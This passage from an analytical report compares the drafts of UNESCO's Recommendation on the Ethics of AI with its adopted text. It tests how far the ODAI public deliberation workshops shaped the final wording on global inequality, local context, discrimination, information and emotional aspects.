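The 24 experts could hardly have read all the comments closely. An equal share would have been about 2,100 comments each in little more than a month, so they presumably relied on summaries. In a summary, a point that hundreds of people made in passing can look stronger than one that a single workshop argued carefully. If that happened, ODAI lost much of its advantage over a survey, which was supposed to be the participants' reasons.

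### Three accounts of the influence

The boldest claim about the deliberations' influence is on the Montréal Declaration's website, which describes the Recommendation as the result of the report on the deliberations and the expert committee's work. That description omits the survey, the regional meetings and nine months of comments and negotiation by governments.

Noiseau and colleagues are more cautious, writing that ODAI actively contributed to the second version of the text by submitting its report, but that it remained to be seen whether the participants' views would survive in the final version. They had good reason to be cautious, because their article went online on 20 May 2021, between two negotiating sessions.

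They then list the five concerns that the project passed on. It is unclear whether the list describes the report's contents or changes that the experts made to the draft. The item on information and communication refers to "adding" recommendations, which suggests a change to the draft, but the item on overlapping forms of discrimination could be advice. Only the second reading, that the experts changed the draft in these five ways, can be tested against the texts.

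At the November 2020 conference session, a UNESCO official credited the workshops with "some inputs", the most modest account of their influence. The claim is plausible, but it would be true of almost any consultation whose organisers read the submissions.

### From the September draft to adoption

Member States had until 31 December 2020 to comment on the September draft. According to UNESCO's rapporteur, 48 of them and two observers did, and the secretariat spent January and February 2021 working the comments into the text. Experts nominated by governments then negotiated it online from 26 to 30 April and from 21 to 25 June. About 300 people took part, and 102 Member States had representatives.

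The first session covered only a small part of the text. Delegates therefore held 12 days of consultations before the second session, in which they went through more than 300 amendments in just over 40 hours. That averages about eight minutes per amendment, but some paragraphs took hours, and delegates withdrew many proposals that had no support.

The rapporteur mentions the 2020 consultation but does not single out the deliberations or connect any amendment to them. She reports that many states praised how inclusively UNESCO had developed the draft. The workshops may have helped the text earn this praise even if no delegate had read the participants' proposals. Critics of deliberation distrust this use of it, because the praise did not depend on how much the experts had taken from the participants.

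Russia proposed adding that states would apply the Recommendation "on a voluntary basis". Several delegations thought this was already understood, but they accepted the addition. By 25 June the meeting had approved UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which is almost identical to the text the General Conference adopted on 23 November.

IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) reported the voluntary wording and highlighted the provision against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. It also noted that some of UNESCO's 193 members were known to carry out such surveillance. The provision is in neither of the expert group's drafts, so it was added after September 2020.

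### The five claimed effects

The baseline for comparison is UNESCO's May 2020 version, most of which the experts had rewritten by September. They cut the values from six to four and the principles from twelve to ten, replaced the eleven policy actions with ten policy areas, and increased the paragraphs from 111 to 141. With so much new material, a reader has a good chance of finding a match for almost any concern.

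| Claimed effect | May 2020 version | September 2020 draft | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequalities of power between countries | Global inequalities, underrepresented countries, monopolies | "Obligation of solidarity"; exploitation by large technology companies | "Responsibility of solidarity"; abuse of market dominance |
| Local context | Respect for local customs; research on fairness in different cultures | Policies suited to each state's circumstances; readiness assessments | Largely kept, with a clearer priority for human rights |
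| Intersectional approach to discrimination | Lists of separate groups | Longer lists; a policy area on gender | A different list; data broken down by gender and other characteristics |
| Information and communication | Discussed in the opening paragraphs, without a policy action | Scattered paragraphs, two of them under health | A policy area of its own |
| Emotional and relational aspects | Research on long-term interaction with AI | Relationships in schools and hospitals, robots, mental health | Mostly kept; users can refuse to interact with an AI system |

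#### Inequalities of power between countries

Much of this was already in the May 2020 version. The experts had written that low- and middle-income countries were underrepresented in the debate on AI ethics, that global inequalities needed attention, and that states should prevent monopolies in AI. ODAI participants who raised the subject were supporting a position the experts had already taken.

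The September draft is much more direct. The experts added that the most technologically advanced countries have an obligation of solidarity with the least advanced, and that poorer countries are more exposed to "exploitation by large technology companies". They called for exchanges between the Global North and the Global South. They also asked states to develop an international legal framework for cooperation, with special attention to poorer countries, whereas in May they had asked states to consider one.

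Most of these passages lost force before adoption. In the adopted text, UNESCO's members have a "responsibility" of solidarity, and poorer countries are exposed to possible "abuses of market dominance". The text refers to the most and least technologically advanced countries instead of the Global North and South, and it omits the call for an international legal framework.

States did gain one protection, which is that companies from countries with ethical standards for AI should now respect those standards when they export to countries that have none. Overall, this element survived in a weaker form that is more about sharing AI's benefits than about who has power over the technology.

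#### Local context

Noiseau and colleagues specifically mention the importance of local context in *applying* the Recommendation. The closest match is in two paragraphs at the start of the September draft's policy section, neither of which was in the May 2020 version. Under these paragraphs, states should take their own circumstances and priorities into account, and UNESCO should develop a method for assessing each state's readiness, including in cultural terms.

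Both remain in the adopted text, although UNESCO will now help only "interested" Member States with the assessment. They are an imperfect match, because a government's priorities may differ from those of a village or a minority within its borders. The adopted text also keeps the September draft's support for local governments that write their own AI policies.

Delegates argued about how much local custom should count. Iran and Russia wanted to remove a reference to the precedence of human rights, and Russia also wanted to remove the reference to local customs and religious traditions. Both references stayed. However, the preamble's concern about neglecting "cultural and ethical pluralism" narrowed to "cultural pluralism".

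The experts had looked beyond Western ethics without prompting from the workshops. When the United Kingdom asked about the source of paragraph 23, which says that every human belongs to a greater whole, the answer was Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people are human through their relations with others. The same idea is in paragraph 14 of the May 2020 version.

#### Discrimination on overlapping grounds

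An intersectional approach looks at combinations of characteristics. Suppose 40 people apply for jobs, ten each from four groups: majority men, majority women, minority men and minority women. An algorithm selects two majority men, eight majority women, eight minority men and two minority women. That makes ten men and ten women, and ten majority and ten minority applicants. Separate checks for sex bias and ethnic bias would find neither, but minority women were selected at a quarter of the rate of minority men.

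None of the three versions uses the word "intersectional" or recommends a check of this kind. In September the experts lengthened their list of grounds for discrimination and added a policy area on gender, but both changes concern one characteristic at a time. A sentence on the "compounding negative effect" of technological divides comes closest, but it describes how they worsen inequality between women and men.

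The list of grounds then became one of the hardest points in the negotiation. Delegates left it unresolved in April and settled it during the later consultations. The final list includes race, colour and descent, which the September list lacked, but omits sexual orientation and gender identity. It ends with "any other grounds", which could cover them.

In its section on data, the adopted text encourages standards for breaking data down by gender and other characteristics. This is the most useful addition for an intersectional check, because finding the problem in the hiring example would require such data. But the wording is not in the September draft, so it is weak evidence that the experts acted on ODAI's report.

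#### Information and communication

This element grew the most. The May 2020 version had no policy action on it. In September the experts expanded the opening discussion of the subject to cover automated news and social media moderation. They also asked states to make sure nobody used AI to spread hate speech and disinformation, particularly during elections, and to support media that report on AI. They put both recommendations at the end of the policy area on health and social well-being, which suggests they added them late or had nowhere better to put them.

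The adopted text has a separate policy area with four paragraphs. Platforms should tell users why they removed a post and let them appeal, and states should teach people how recommender systems affect what they see. The passage about elections is gone, and media literacy has become the main remedy for disinformation.

The experts added recommendations on the subject, as Noiseau and colleagues claim, but did not create the separate policy area. The September draft had ten policy areas and the text sent to the April meeting had eleven, so the secretariat probably added the new one when it revised the draft in early 2021. By then the secretariat was working from governments' comments.

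#### Emotions and relationships

Participants who discussed the education scenario had assessed paragraph 71 of the May 2020 version, on research into AI in teaching. In September the experts added that "emotional and social aspects" are vital to relationships between teachers and students, and among students. They also asked healthcare providers to consider a patient's relationships with family and staff, and called for guidelines on companion robots and research on AI's harms to mental health. On these subjects, the May 2020 version had little more than a paragraph on the effects of long-term interaction with AI.

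Of the five, this change is the most likely to have resulted from the workshops. It is large, it came at the right time, and part of it is in a paragraph that ODAI groups had in front of them. The education sheet had also mentioned the loss of contact with teachers. However, parents, teachers and doctors who answered the survey could easily have made the same point.

Nearly all of it remained in the adopted text. "Emotional and social aspects" became "relational and social aspects", which replaced one half of the team's phrase with the other. States also strengthened some passages. Under the adopted text, users should be able to refuse to deal with an AI system and ask for a human, and public awareness efforts should cover technologies that recognise or imitate emotions.

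### Changes outside the team's list

The environment is not among the five, but the changes on that subject fit what some participants said at least as well. A teenager at the Kids Code Jeunesse session wanted companies to be accountable for where they get their resources. Under the September draft, states should assess the impact of extracting raw materials for AI, which the May 2020 version did not mention. The draft also calls for local and Indigenous communities to take part in developing AI systems for environmental protection. The adopted text goes further, with a provision that "AI should not be used" where the harm to the environment is disproportionate.

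The revisions added some references to Indigenous peoples and removed others. In May the experts named Indigenous peoples' representatives first among the groups that should take part in governing AI. In September they removed that list and instead included Indigenous communities in monitoring the Recommendation. The final version of the monitoring paragraph refers only to people in vulnerable situations. Elsewhere, the adopted text contains a request for teaching materials in Indigenous languages and a new reference to Indigenous peoples' self-governance of their data. None of these passages deals with how UNESCO consults Indigenous peoples, which was the main complaint in August 2020.

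### Why a matching passage proves little

When the experts revised the text, they had comments from more than 800 survey responses, the regional meetings and UN agencies. Many of the commenters must have noticed the same gaps. If a workshop in Montréal and a ministry elsewhere both pointed out the lack of policies on information and communication, the September draft would look the same whichever of them the experts listened to.

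Changes made after September show how easily the text could match participants' views without the workshops having influenced it. Under the adopted paragraph on AI in teaching, systems that monitor pupils or predict their behaviour must meet strict requirements and may not extract sensitive information. A group that had just discussed AthenIA, the English program with the electronic headband, could well have asked for these rules. But the experts who received ODAI's report did not include them in their draft, and the rules appeared only after governments had started to comment.

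Distinctive ideas would be better evidence of the deliberations' influence, because fewer other people would have suggested them. The intersectional approach is the most distinctive of the five, but it has the weakest match in the adopted text. The concerns with the clearest matches, such as global inequality and disinformation, would come up in almost any consultation on AI.

The workshops may still have influenced the text. The experts may have accepted an idea and put it in their own words, or a point from the workshops may have persuaded them because the survey had raised it too. Finding out would require the experts' working papers, with the source of each change marked, or interviews with the people who drafted the paragraphs. Comparing the text line by line with the proposals in ODAI's full report would also help, especially if unusual phrases appeared in both.

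### Later uses of the method

Algora Lab and the Observatory on the Societal Impacts of AI produced a deliberation guide in partnership with CIFAR, the Canadian research organisation. The Montréal Declaration's website refers readers to it for the method used in the UNESCO project. For future deliberations, Noiseau and colleagues also offer advice on coordination, tools, recruiting facilitators, and equity and inclusion. They warn that genuine representativeness takes time and effort, and that everyone involved has to help build the project.

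The Recommendation gives governments a reason to use such methods. Since September 2020 the text has included "ethical deliberation" among the ways to handle conflicts between its values, which is close to what ODAI groups did when they chose three tensions in a scenario. Canada later held its own Open Dialogue on AI, which CIFAR and Algora Lab helped run.
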